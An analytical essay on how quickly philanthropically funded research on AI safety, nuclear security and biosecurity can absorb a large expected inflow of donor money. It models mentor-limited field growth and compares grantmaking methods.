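# How fast philanthropically funded research on catastrophic risks can grow without losing quality

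## The research fields, their funders and their growth so far

Catastrophic-risk research studies how to prevent events that could kill very large numbers of people or end civilisation. Most of it falls into three fields. AI safety deals with the harm that advanced AI systems could do, either through misuse or by acting in ways their makers did not intend. It includes technical work on the models themselves and non-technical work on law, policy and public advocacy. Nuclear security deals with nuclear war, the spread of nuclear weapons and the theft of the material used to make them. Biosecurity deals with pandemics, including those that might begin with a laboratory accident or a pathogen built as a weapon.

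Independent research in all three fields has relied heavily on a few private donors. The usual explanation is that a company cannot charge anyone for preventing a pandemic, and a government that lowers a global risk pays the whole cost while sharing the benefit with the rest of the world. Governments spend far more than any foundation on nuclear forces, safeguards and biodefence, but much of that money stays inside ministries and state laboratories, and officials have little reason to pay outsiders to question official doctrine. AI companies employ their own safety researchers, who work mainly on their employer's products and need its permission to publish. Public bodies came late to AI safety. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, only in 2023.

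### Grants and the people who make them

A foundation holds money for charitable ends, either as an endowment or as regular transfers from living donors. A grant usually begins with a proposal and a budget. A grantmaker at the foundation reads the proposal, talks to the applicant and to people who know the work, and recommends whether to fund it. A senior colleague, a board or the donor then makes the decision. The foundation pays the money out over a fixed term, often one to three years, and asks for reports along the way. Some grants fund a named project and others support an organisation in general, but in both cases the salaries end with the grant unless somebody renews it. Researchers call pay that comes from expiring grants, without a permanent post, "soft money". Funders also pay for field-building, which means training, new organisations and careers, in the hope of having more people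 to fund later.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the biggest funder of AI safety and also supports biosecurity. It began as a vehicle for giving away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, who launched a foundation called Good Ventures in 2011. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, Open Philanthropy was funding AI safety work before either OpenAI or Anthropic existed. (Coefficient Giving is the main funder of Transformer, a news outlet on AI.) In November 2025 Open Philanthropy took its current name and opened its funds to outside donors who want to give more than $250,000 a year. A month earlier, it had published a post conceding that it held a concentrated share of philanthropic money for AI safety and asking other funders to correct its blind spots.

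Other funders are smaller or work differently. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and runs funds that pool their gifts. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money mainly from Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype. It asks several people to judge the same applications separately and combines their judgements with a formula. The MacArthur Foundation was for decades one of the largest private supporters of nuclear-security research, though it has no comparable role in AI safety. It then left the nuclear field, and private funding there fell.

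### Growth rate, absorptive capacity and quality

A growth rate is the yearly percentage change in a field's people, money, organisations or papers. It needs to be clear each time which of these is meant, because a field's funding can double in the same year that its staff grows by a fifth.

Absorptive capacity is the amount of new money a field can turn into useful work in a given period before the return on each further dollar falls sharply. The return falls when the field runs out of good applicants, managers and supervisors, though more money may still increase the total value of its work. A field that would waste an extra billion dollars in one year might use it well over five, particularly if some of it went into training in the first two.

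Research quality covers four separate properties: rigour, relevance to the risk, originality, and independence from funders. In a test of whether an AI model can help a novice grow a dangerous virus, rigour means having enough participants and a fair comparison group, and relevance means that the task resembles something a real attacker would have to do. A rigorous and relevant test still lacks originality if it repeats what three earlier ones found. Independence is the hardest property for outsiders to judge, because it depends on whether the researchers would have published a result that embarrassed their funder. A field can improve on one property while getting worse on another, so a single verdict that "quality fell" during an expansion doesn't show which properties changed.

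### How many people work on AI safety

According to a September 2025 headcount, AI safety has about 1,100 full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE is a year of full-time work, whether done by one person or shared among part-timers. The same compiler estimated about 400 FTEs in 2022. The technical side grew from about 300 to 600, and the non-technical side from about 100 to 500.

The compiler looked for AI safety organisations with ordinary web searches and an AI research tool, visited their websites, and estimated how many people at each one worked on the subject. The resulting list had 70 technical organisations with 645 FTEs, including a few that had closed, and 45 non-technical organisations with 489 FTEs. It therefore measures employment at organisations recognisable as AI safety organisations. An academic objected that many university researchers work on the problem without using the label,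 that the list left out several Chinese groups, and that his own centre had about 18 technical FTEs rather than the 10 listed. The list also overcounts in places. It gives 25 FTEs to a Cambridge centre where someone who works there estimates that perhaps a quarter of the staff do relevant work, and it includes one organisation twice, with 10 staff in one row and 40 in another. The academic expected the omissions to outweigh the overcounting, and the other comments mostly support this.

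The growth rate is less certain than the total. An exponential curve fitted to the technical data from 2010 to 2025 gives growth of 21% a year in FTEs and 24% a year in organisations. But growing from 400 people to 1,100 in three years means about 40% a year. The rates differ partly because the curve includes a slow decade before 2020, and partly because it leaves out non-technical staff, whose number grew fivefold between the two estimates.

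The rest of the gap is probably an artefact of the 2022 estimate, which rested on an older and shorter list. That estimate put the whole field at 400 FTEs, but on the 2025 list, organisations that already existed by the end of 2022 account for about 700. Starting from 700, growth to 2025 is only about 17% a year. That figure is too low, because it counts those organisations' 2025 staff as if they were already there in 2022. Any yearly curve drawn from the published list would share this flaw, because the list has only one staff figure for each organisation. The 40% figure is too high, because it counts organisations that the compiler overlooked in 2022 as new. The data support only a growth rate somewhere between the two.

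Other indicators have also risen, including the number of AI safety papers. The number of researchers who list AI governance as an interest on their Google Scholar profiles grew from 45 to more than 300 over the same three years. However, anyone can add that label, and some of those who did were surely doing much the same work before.

### How much money the field receives

Money seems to have grown faster than staff. According to a rough estimate from mid-2026, philanthropic giving to AI safety nonprofits is about $1.6 billion for the year and growing about 1.6-fold annually. About $1.2 billion of it comes from Coefficient Giving and $400 million from all other donors. The estimate rests almost entirely on the judgement of one person, who described it as a guess from public information, used a slightly selective definition of AI safety, and published no list of grants that others could add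 up.

This estimate may be too high. *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026) puts Coefficient Giving's entire annual budget, which covers global health and animal welfare as well as AI, at about $1 billion. According to an Associated Press report carried by KSL, the organisation has directed more than $8 billion to all its causes since 2014, an average of well under $1 billion a year. If it now spends $1.2 billion on AI safety alone, its budget has jumped. That is possible, since its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in July 2026 that the organisation "might grow a lot" in response to the new AI wealth, and it had just raised its commitment to GiveWell, which recommends charities in global health, to $1 billion. But the true figure could plausibly be half the estimate.

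Dividing $1.6 billion by 1,100 FTEs also gives an oddly high figure, about $1.5 million each, even though many of those 1,100 work for companies or governments and draw no philanthropic salary. This is partly because the headcount is a year older than the money estimate and probably too low. Philanthropic money also buys computing time, student stipends, events and political advocacy, and funders may record a multi-year grant entirely in the year they award it. The two measures differ widely for Redwood Research, a small laboratory that studies how to contain untrustworthy AI systems. The headcount lists it at 10 FTEs, while Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, describes it as running on a $36 million grant.

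Earlier estimates were much smaller, commonly about $100 million a year for 2023 and 2024. Growth explains only part of the difference, because working back from $1.6 billion at 1.6-fold a year still gives about $625 million for 2024. The earlier estimates mostly added up grants that a few funders had already published and labelled as AI safety, so they missed late disclosures, private donors and much policy work. The new estimate may also be too high, or growth may have been well above 1.6-fold a year in the last two years. Nobody can say how much of the gap each explanation accounts for until someone publishes a proper tally of grants.

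### The expected inflow

Much larger sums are now in prospect. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*, it offered 980 million shares at $83 each, a price that could value the company at around $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, and a report carried by KSL valued that pledge at $112 billion at the listing price. In March, when private investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, Transformer calculated that the same pledge was worth $37.8 billion. The founders pledged nothing more in those eight months. The increase came from the rise in the value of their shares, and a fall would shrink the pledge just as quickly.

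The Anthropic founders' pledges are also voluntary and revocable (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). Earlier wealthy donors have a mixed record. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have managed to give away their fortunes, though he expects urgency about AI to make this group give faster. David Callahan, who edits the trade publication Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that very rich people tend to give modestly or not at all in the early years, but that he expects the Anthropic founders to follow through eventually.

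Anthropic shareholders who want to donate have to wait to sell much of their stock, because a lock-up stops existing shareholders from selling for a time after a listing. Anthropic's lock-up has many stages. Employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35% after the first quarterly results, Mint reported. After that, most of them must fix the price, amount and date of each sale well in advance, and many face a 60-day waiting period. The end date often given in the press, "spring 2027", is roughly right for the bulk of many employees' holdings but wrong for the founders. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* reports from the prospectus that the founders may transfer up to 29% of their holdings after the results for the first quarter of 2027 or on the 180th day, whichever comes first, and the remainder after the third-quarter results or on the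 365th day. Those dates fall no later than about mid-May and mid-November 2027.

The founders are one source among several. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* relays TechCrunch's reckoning of three more:

- Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund received 5% of the company's shares, worth about $80 billion at a price near $95.
- Employees may have pledged about $23 billion in shares to charities of their choice.
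- The company matches those gifts, at three to one for longer-serving staff and one to one for newer staff, which could add about $53 billion.

The OpenAI Foundation, the charitable parent of ChatGPT developer OpenAI, held 26% of the company in May 2026. Ransohoff valued that stake at about $220 billion, based on a company valuation of $850 billion.

Ransohoff, who heads work on public goods at the payments company Stripe, turned such holdings into a yearly flow, and much of the later discussion starts from her sum. She added the OpenAI Foundation's $220 billion to $90 billion for Anthropic's founders and $60 billion for its employees. That made $370 billion, and she assumed that the holders would want to spend 10% of it each year: $37 billion. If both companies doubled in value and donors aimed for 15%, the flow would come closer to $100 billion. All charitable giving in the United States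 is about $600 billion a year, so the addition would amount to between 6% and 17%. The 10% is the softest part of the sum. Ransohoff chose it because foundations on average pay out 5 to 9% of their assets a year and donor-advised funds 20 to 25%. (A donor-advised fund is a charitable account: the donor gives up the money and takes the tax relief at once, then recommends grants from it later.)

Her inputs have changed since May, but they still give an answer of the same scale. She assumed that the founders held 13% of Anthropic, whereas the $112 billion figure implies a little over 9%, but the company also listed at well above the $900 billion she used. With November's figures and the Public Benefit Fund included, the same method gives about $49 billion a year. Stan reported in September that Berger expects roughly $40 billion, a modelled projection that depends on both companies listing.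 That the two figures are close is weak confirmation, since anyone who starts from the same two valuations will get a similar result.

### Money pledged, money available and money for catastrophic risks

These figures cover every cause from malaria to the arts, and they mix promises with cash.

| Source | Headline value | When grants can follow | Who chooses the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic founders' pledges | $112 billion at the listing price | Partly from about May 2027, mostly from about November 2027 | Each founder |
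| Anthropic employees' pledges and the company match | About $76 billion | In stages, with much of it from spring 2027 | Each employee |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | About $80 billion | It has begun, with a first commitment of $200 million | The fund, for work on AI's benefits to humanity |
| OpenAI Foundation | About $220 billion in May 2026 | As it finds ways to turn its stake into cash | The foundation |

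The second column adds up to almost $490 billion, but very little of that was available to spend in November 2026. Shares have to be sold before the money can be spent, and Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* reported that the stock dropped on its second day because investors feared such sales. Money given to a donor-advised fund may sit there for years before any of it reaches a charity.

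The amount that will reach catastrophic-risk research is even harder to estimate. The Public Benefit Fund's first commitment pays for research on AI's effects on workers. Many Anthropic employees have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations to wherever they do the most good. Its supporters may fund AI safety, but they may just as well fund bed nets or animal welfare. The $1.6 billion estimate came with guesses that 17% of the founders' wealth would go to good AI safety work and 14% of the employees' would go to good causes of this kind, and with a warning not to defer to either number. For the founders, 17% means about $24 billion at the listing price. Spending a tenth of that each year would alone provide $2.4 billion annually, 50% more than the whole field is thought to receive now. The guess about employees looks too high because it implies about $50 billion,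 more than twice what TechCrunch thinks employees have pledged to all causes.

Whether there will be enough to spend the money on depends partly on which projects donors consider good. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* describes money arriving faster than anyone can currently absorb it. Ransohoff thinks a charitable sector that already handles $600 billion a year could probably take another $50 billion without much trouble, but that these particular donors may not find $50 billion of projects they want to support. One reader of her essay replied that the United States has more than 1.5 million charities, that nearly nine in ten of them operate on less than $500,000 a year, and that $50 billion would give 200,000 of them $250,000 each. This is a strong objection about charity in general, but it has little bearing on catastrophic-risk research, where few of those charities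 work and the pool of recipients is about the size of the headcount above.

Some of the most obvious recipients will also refuse money from AI companies or their executives. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, told Transformer that it takes none and that it has turned down more than its written rule requires. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, does accept money from the large laboratories. Several other safety organisations have no published policy on gifts from laboratory employees.

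## Why more money does not produce more research at once

Research grants mostly pay for people's time. A funder that doubles its budget can buy twice as much research only if it finds twice as many people who are able and willing to do it. Otherwise, much of the extra money just raises the pay of people already doing the work.

### Higher pay or more researchers

Romer (2001) sets out the arithmetic in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*. Leaving equipment aside, spending on research equals the number of researchers times their average pay. If spending rises by 20% and the number of researchers can't change, pay rises by 20% and the amount of research stays the same. This is hard to see from inside one laboratory, because a laboratory with a new grant can hire, but it hires from another laboratory, which then has a vacancy.

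The economist Austan Goolsbee measured how much of this happens in practice by comparing the pay of American scientists and engineers with changes in federal research spending over time (*Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, 1998). His pay data came from the Current Population Survey, a large government survey of households. During the defence build-up of 1980 to 1984, federal research spending rose by 11% as a share of national income. According to Romer's report of the estimates, this raised physicists' pay by 6.2% and aeronautical engineers' pay by 5%. *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, a journalist's account of the study, notes that mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, got no such rise, so a general boom in engineering is an unlikely explanation.

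Goolsbee concluded that conventional estimates of the effect of government research spending may be 30 to 50% too high, because they count higher pay as more research. Companies that receive no federal money also have to match the higher pay to keep their staff, and some do less research as a result.

Later evidence is more encouraging. Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen studied defence research spending in rich countries over 23 years (summarised in ITIF, 2021). A 10% increase in government-funded research led to 4.3% more privately funded research, and the increase reflected additional research jobs as well as higher labour costs, according to the abstract quoted in The National Interest's *Note to Trump*. This is compatible with Goolsbee's result, which Romer presents as a short-run effect, because pay can rise before employment does. The later study related private research to government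 spending in earlier periods, which gives companies time to recruit and people time to train.

How much later is uncertain. *Defensive Hiring*, which links US patents from 1970 to 2019 to stock-market estimates of their value, found that a 1% higher payoff in a research area attracted only 0.14% more inventors to it. If researchers responded to pay in the same way, N would grow in proportion to w^0.14 and E in proportion to w^1.14. Doubling the budget would then raise pay by about 84% and the number of researchers by about 9%. After 1996 the response was only 0.07%, which would give about 5% more researchers. Patent values are only a rough stand-in for salaries, so these figures are meant to illustrate the scale of the effect.

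Catastrophic-risk fields should be able to grow more easily than a profession like physics, which can't grow much without training more physicists. Because these fields are small, with about 1,100 people in one of them, they can recruit from the far larger number of software engineers, biologists and lawyers who already have most of the skills they need. A modest rise in pay might attract plenty of applicants, but few of them will know the field, and the people who could teach them are already busy.

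### The managers who train new managers

The economist Edith Penrose asked whether something inherent in a company limits how fast it can grow, however much capital and demand it has. She published her answer in *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959). *Edith Penrose's influence on economic analysis, strategic management and political economy* (Michie and Oughton, 2024) traces that answer partly to a case study of the Hercules Powder Company, where she had been a visiting fellow.

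Penrose starts from the fact that managers are useful partly because they know their company and have worked with each other. A manager hired from outside, however able, has to acquire that experience on the job. Only the existing managers can pass it on, and they must do so while running the company. Mahoney (2009) notes in *50th Anniversary of Penrose (1959) Dynamic Resource-Based Approach* that even greeting new staff takes up managers' time, before any training begins. The existing team can therefore absorb only a limited number of people in a given period. A company that expands faster than that becomes less efficient, and Kor and Mahoney (2004), in *Edith Penrose's (1959) Contributions to the Resource-based View of Strategic Management*, cite her conclusion that such growth is unprofitable.

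Penrose's limit applies to the rate of growth, not to size. Once the newcomers know their jobs, the experienced managers get their time back and the newcomers can help train the next group.

Suppose a research laboratory has ten experienced researchers, and each newcomer does half as much useful work in the first year as an experienced researcher while taking up a fifth of an experienced colleague's time. If the laboratory hires ten people at once, they contribute as much as five experienced researchers but use up the time of two, so the staff doubles while output rises by only 30%. If hiring then stops, output catches up with the size of the staff a year later. If the laboratory instead keeps doubling its staff every year, half its people are always new, and each person produces on average 65% of what an experienced researcher would. Total output still doubles every year, so this may be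 acceptable, depending on how soon the work is needed.

There is less evidence for Penrose's limit than its fame suggests. *How does top management team composition matter for continual growth?* (2018), which tests a version of it on listed manufacturers, describes it as one of the less investigated parts of her theory. A research field also differs from a company because it can grow through new organisations, without waiting for existing ones to expand. But new organisations need leaders, and if they come from existing laboratories, those laboratories lose the people who were training their recruits.

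### What newcomers need to know already

In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) used the title phrase to mean a company's ability to recognise valuable outside knowledge, take it in and apply it, a narrower idea than a field's ability to use money. They argued that this ability depends largely on what the company's people already know, and part of their support came from psychology. In one experiment they cite, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned Lisp much more effectively than students who had never programmed, partly because they better understood what the programming concepts meant. People who stop practising a type of problem before they have mastered it carry little over to the next one, so brief exposure isn't enough.

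The same reasoning explains why an organisation can't gain this ability just by hiring experts. Some of the knowledge it needs is about how it works, what it has already tried, and which colleague understands which problem. Cohen and Levinthal cite earlier findings that new technical staff take considerable time to become part of a company's work. An experienced virologist can help a new biosecurity group a great deal with virology from the first day, but may still need a year to learn which findings are too dangerous to publish and what a health ministry can do with a recommendation.

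Knowledge of this kind also accumulates. Learning something this year makes related learning easier next year, so an organisation that has spent steadily on a subject will get more from a sudden increase in funding than one that starts from nothing. In the extreme case, which Cohen and Levinthal call "lockout", a company stops investing in a fast-moving field and never catches up, partly because it no longer knows enough to notice what it is missing. Their statistical test, which examined how much companies in different industries choose to spend on research, supports the idea that prior knowledge matters, but it doesn't measure how fast a laboratory can grow.

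### The cost of compressing time

Trying to build up experience faster by spending more each year gets expensive, as Dierickx and Cool (1989) explain in *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage*. They compare a company's know-how to the water in a bathtub. Research spending is the tap, and knowledge that goes out of date drains through a leak. A company can turn up the tap at once, but the water level takes time to rise. They also retell an old joke in which an English lord tells an American that growing a fine lawn is simple but takes five centuries of upkeep.

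Dierickx and Cool argue that spending on research at a given rate over some period adds more know-how than spending at twice the rate for half as long, and they cite studies from the 1960s in support. They call the reason "time compression diseconomies", meaning that when time is fixed, adding more of any other input brings diminishing returns. For example, students on a one-year MBA may not learn as much as students on a two-year course, even with twice the teaching.

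Building the same stock of know-how in half the time more than doubles yearly spending, but it does not necessarily double the total cost. Suppose that spending at a yearly rate r adds r^b to the stock each year, where b is between 0 and 1. Halving the time then multiplies yearly spending by 2^(1/b) and the total cost by 2^(1/b − 1). With b = 0.7, yearly spending rises 2.7-fold and the total cost rises by about 35%. The total doubles only if b is as low as 0.5. Nobody has estimated b for catastrophic-risk research.

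Dierickx and Cool warn that many assets don't behave this way, and the best test of their idea supports the warning. Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida (2018), in *Time compression (dis)economies*, examined 459 oil and gas projects and found that only 12% would have cost more if the company had gone faster. The other 88% would have cost less at a faster pace. An oil platform is a poor model for a research field, because a builder can add cranes more easily than a laboratory can add experienced supervisors. But the result is a good reason not to assume that slow growth is always efficient. A field in which applicants wait six months for a decision, or in which able supervisors have no money for students, could speed up and save money.

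Costa, Cool and Dierickx (2018), in *Diseconomies of Time Compression*, trace the extra cost of rushing a process to how productive it is, how long one cycle takes, and how much it can absorb at once. In a research field, these roughly correspond to how many trainees succeed, how long a trainee takes to become a trainer, and how many people each trainer can handle. These three quantities are enough to build a simple model.

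### How growth changes the mix of experience

The first step is to work out how experienced a growing field can be. Suppose it has grown at a constant rate g for at least t years, and that a share a of its people leave each year. If the field has N people now, it had N/(1 + g)^t people t years ago, and (1 − a)^t of those are still there. Everyone else has joined since. The share of the field that joined within the last t years is therefore

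1 − ((1 − a)/(1 + g))^t

With 10% of people leaving each year, the formula gives these results for three years:

| Yearly growth in people | Share with under three years in the field | Newcomers per experienced person |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27% | 0.4 |
| 25% | 63% | 1.7 |
| 60% | 82% | 4.6 |
| 100% | 91% | 10 |

A field that doubles every year has ten newcomers for each person with three years' experience, however good the recruits or their training. Those few experienced people have to do most of the managing, reviewing and supervising, as well as the hardest research.

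The two ways of reading the AI safety headcount imply that the field grew by about 17% or 40% a year between 2022 and 2025. If 10% of people left each year, between 54% and 73% of those in the field in 2025 would have joined within the previous three years. On the non-technical side, the reported fivefold growth would mean that 85% were newcomers, though that figure is probably too high.

"Newcomer" here means someone new to the field, and some newcomers have twenty years of experience elsewhere. The formula also assumes that established researchers and newcomers are equally likely to leave. If most who leave are newcomers who didn't settle, the field keeps more of its established researchers than the table shows.

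### The mentor limit

The second step is to ask how fast a field can grow if every newcomer needs a mentor. Suppose a share s of the field mentors, each mentor trains m people a year, and a share p of the trainees stay. New entrants are then smp as a share of the field, and a share a of existing staff leave, so the growth rate is

g = smp − a

A field of 100 people, a fifth of whom mentor (s = 0.2), would grow by 26% in a year if each mentor trained three people (m = 3), 60% of trainees stayed (p = 0.6) and 10% of the original staff left (a = 0.1). The 20 mentors would train 60 people, of whom 36 would stay, and ten of the original staff would leave, so the field would end the year with 126 people.

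The field can't keep growing at this rate, because the 36 new people aren't ready to mentor anyone. Suppose that entrants need k = 3 years in the field before they can mentor, and that a share q = 0.2 of those who stay that long become mentors. If nobody else is about to qualify, the number of mentors falls for three years as some of the original 20 leave. The field's growth drops from 26% in the first year to 16%, 10% and then 6%. It recovers in the fifth year, when the first entrants begin to mentor, and then stays close to 10%.

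The long-run rate comes from following the mentors. Next year's mentors are the present ones who stay, plus the newly qualified. The newly qualified entered k years ago, when each mentor was adding mp people a year. Of those entrants, (1 − a)^k are still present and a share q of them become mentors. If the number of mentors grows by a constant factor λ each year, there were fewer mentors k years ago by a factor of λ^(−k). Putting these together gives

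λ = (1 − a) + q(1 − a)^k · mp · λ^(−k)

With the numbers above, this becomes λ = 0.9 + 0.262/λ³, so λ is about 1.10. The field grows by about 10% a year, well under half its starting rate, and mentors fall from 20% of the field to 11%. If entrants could mentor at once (k = 0), the field would grow by 26% a year, so the delay accounts for the whole difference.

All these inputs are assumptions, chosen as plausible round numbers, so the model is more useful for showing which inputs matter than for making exact predictions. The section on recruitment and training below gives the ratios that real training programmes achieve.

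| Change to one input | First-year growth | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 10% |
| Each mentor trains 6 people a year instead of 3 | 62% | 20% |
| 90% of trainees stay instead of 60% | 44% | 16% |
| 40% of remaining entrants become mentors instead of 20% | 26% | 20% |
| Entrants can mentor after 2 years instead of 3 | 26% | 13% |
| 5% of staff leave each year instead of 10% | 31% | 15% |
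| 20% of staff leave each year instead of 10% | 16% | −1% |

Long-run growth depends most on the number of trainees per mentor, the share who stay and the share who go on to mentor. Only the product of these three enters the equation, so raising any one of them by a tenth has the same effect, adding about 1.3 percentage points to yearly growth. Cutting attrition by a tenth adds 1.1 points, and shortening the delay by a tenth adds 0.8. Attrition deserves more attention than this ranking suggests, because if it doubles to 20%, the field eventually shrinks, even though it still grows by 16% in the first year.

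The funder's budget isn't in the equation, so money helps only if it changes one of the inputs, for instance by paying for jobs that trainees can stay in or by freeing mentors from other duties. Funding more trainee places without finding more mentors changes m, and may well make p and q worse.

The imaginary field grows by an average of 17% a year over its first three years, which matches the lower of the two figures for AI safety. AI safety would have needed much better inputs than these, or many recruits who joined without training under a mentor, to reach the upper figure of 40%. The second explanation is quite likely, since many of its recruits were already trained in similar work.

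### What loosens the limit

Hiring senior people from other fields is the most direct way around the delay. If the imaginary field each year recruits outsiders who can mentor, one for every ten mentors it already has, its long-run growth rises from 10% to about 17% a year. To sustain that rate, the number of outsiders recruited each year has to grow with the field. Adding ten outsiders once to the original 20 mentors eventually makes the field about 50% larger than it would have been, but growth then returns to 10% a year.

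Outsiders can also improve the research itself. Cohen and Levinthal argue that people with different backgrounds make connections that a uniform group would miss, as long as they share enough knowledge to understand each other. The main drawbacks are the salaries needed to compete with outsiders' current pay and the time they need to learn the field. A senior chemist who starts supervising biosecurity students in the first month may teach them chemistry well but have them work on a minor risk.

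Recruiting abroad widens the pool further. American universities expanded their doctoral programmes in science and engineering from about 12,500 degrees in 1986 to 19,000 in 1995. According to Romer, the number going to American citizens grew only from 8,000 to 10,000, while the number going to foreigners doubled from 4,500 to 9,000. Nuclear security can recruit abroad less than AI safety can, because some of its work requires a security clearance.

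Doubling the number of trainees per mentor doubles long-run growth in the table, but only if the trainees do just as well with half the attention. Suppose that in the larger groups 40% of trainees stay instead of 60%, and 15% of those who stay become mentors instead of 20%. First-year growth then rises from 26% to 38%, but long-run growth stays at 10%. A funder who judged the change by the first year's numbers would think it a great success, and would need at least three more years to see that the extra trainees hadn't produced any extra mentors. Groups can grow with less risk if someone other than the mentor takes over part of the work, such as a research manager who runs the weekly meetings and notices when a project has stalled.

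If AI systems can answer trainees' routine questions and check their code, each mentor may be able to handle more people, and newcomers may be ready to mentor sooner. AI also lets funding produce results sooner, since a funder can buy computing time in an afternoon. But experienced researchers with good AI tools may prefer to use them in place of junior staff, which could reduce the supply of future mentors. Output would then rise without much growth in headcount, and the field would train fewer of the people it needs to check whether that output is right.

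## How funders select grants when budgets rise

Few people can select research grants well, because it takes knowledge of the field, and most of those who have it are already busy in other jobs. A funder whose budget doubles can hire more grantmakers, review each grant less thoroughly or make larger grants. Coefficient Giving did all three in 2026, as it explains in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

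### From application to decision

A grant often begins with a request for proposals, in which a funder describes the work it wants and invites people to apply. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) did this for technical work. Other funders accept applications all year.

The grantmaker discards the clear mismatches and investigates the rest. If a new group has no results to show, a reference from someone who has worked with its founders may be the best evidence available. The budget is usually negotiable. The grantmaker can ask the applicant to enlarge one project and drop another, change the length of the grant, or make the second half of the money conditional on reaching a milestone.

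When the grant nears its end, the grantmaker repeats the process, this time with results to consider. Some renewals take very little time. In others, the grantmaker reviews the organisation's plans in detail and may encourage it to expand.

Many large grants now begin without any application. Instead, staff decide what the field is missing, look for someone to found it, and help that person start, as Luke Muehlhauser, a senior grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, describes in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026). This takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications. In *three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* (2025), his colleague Jake Mendel gives the example of a researcher who asked him for $10,000 of computing time. Mendel encouraged the researcher to plan something bigger, and their conversations led to a $1 million grant and then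 a start-up that verifies software mathematically.

### Four ways of choosing

Funders without a large staff choose grants in other ways. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recruits a panel of part-time recommenders for each round. BlueDot Impact, which trains people for AI safety and biosecurity, runs open calls for small grants. Manifund, an online platform for funding projects in public, gives budgets to regrantors, who choose which projects to fund. The FTX Future Fund also relied on regrantors before it collapsed in 2022. Most of the figures below come from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026).

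| Method | Time to a decision | Where the effort goes | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff-led grantmaking | Up to three months for Coefficient Giving's open programmes, and 12 days for one urgent grant | Close study of a few hundred grants a year | An area goes unfunded because nobody on the staff understands it |
| Panel of recommenders | Just over five months in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round | Several people read the same applications | Applicants whom a recommender already trusts do better than strangers |
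| Open call for small grants | Five days on average for BlueDot's smallest grants | Mostly on rejections | Good work loses out because the applicant describes it badly |
| Regranting | A few days to about a week | One person, who often knows the applicant | Nobody catches that person's mistakes or favours to friends |

Funders who run open calls may have to read many applications to give out little money. In 2026, grantmaking.ai, a scheme hosted by Manifund, received 581 applications and funded 33, with grants averaging about $30,000. The Long-Term Future Fund took applications at any time for years. Its managers generally worked three to ten hours a week, according to *reflections on my time on the long term future fund*. The fund made 100 to 200 grants a year until 2024 but only 20 in 2025, and it closed in August 2026. Its successor has one full-time employee.

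Evaluating grants costs little compared with the grants themselves. Lightcone Commons, a new scheme modelled on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's process, adds a 5% fee to its grants, including 2% for the evaluators. Manifund estimates that Coefficient Giving has the equivalent of 75 full-time people working on AI safety, including support staff, for about $1 billion of grants. If each of them costs $250,000 a year, their total cost is also about 2% of the grants. A funder could afford to double its staff if it could find the people.

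### Judging a hundred applications against the clock

The Survival and Flourishing Fund first filters applications quickly through about 40 "speculators", who each have roughly $400,000 to $500,000 that they can grant immediately. In the 2024 round, applications that attracted at least $10,000 of this money went on to twelve recommenders. Each recommender estimated how valuable further dollars would be to each applicant, for example by putting a high value on the first $100,000 and almost none on anything beyond that. The donors decided how much money each recommender would control. A program then took the recommenders in turn, giving $1,000 at a time to the application that recommender valued most, until the money ran out. This system favors an applicant with one enthusiastic recommender over an applicant that all twelve mildly approve of.

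The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, one of the twelve, compared the work to blitz chess in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* (2024). He had well over 100 applications to judge, and about $1 million depended on his choices. The group met three or four times for three hours each, which allowed about seven minutes per application even if members discussed nothing else. Outside the meetings, he read most applications once, looked at a few of the attached documents and gave a score. The most promising applicants got a phone call of 30 to 60 minutes, and very few got more.

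Mowshowitz felt most confident when he had a single signal that was very hard to fake, such as an excellent piece of work he could check himself or a recommendation from someone he trusted. He admits this favours insiders, and says he tried to correct for it but probably didn't do enough. An unknown applicant with a good project needed more of his time than a known one, and he had no time to spare. Adding money to such a round without adding hours would let recommenders fund more of the projects they already recognise, without helping them identify others.

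Applicants had also adapted to the selection process. After his first round in 2021, Mowshowitz wrote that the process rewarded those who asked for large sums and told a simple story with credible names in it. In 2024 many applicants did this, and some asked for far more than their organisation had ever spent. He responded by marking down inflated requests and rewarding modest ones.

Recommendations in the 2026 round totalled $63 million, more than twice the upper end of the fund's estimate, and the round went less smoothly. The chief executive of the company that runs the process acknowledged confusion, delayed decisions and a backlash from some evaluators, and said the company had not carried out some of the evaluators' recommendations. The fund has since set up a panel of nine outside organisations to advise on disputed grants.

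### How many grantmakers a larger budget needs

Muehlhauser wrote that a new AI grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. At those rates, distributing $1.6 billion a year would take 16 to 53 grantmakers.

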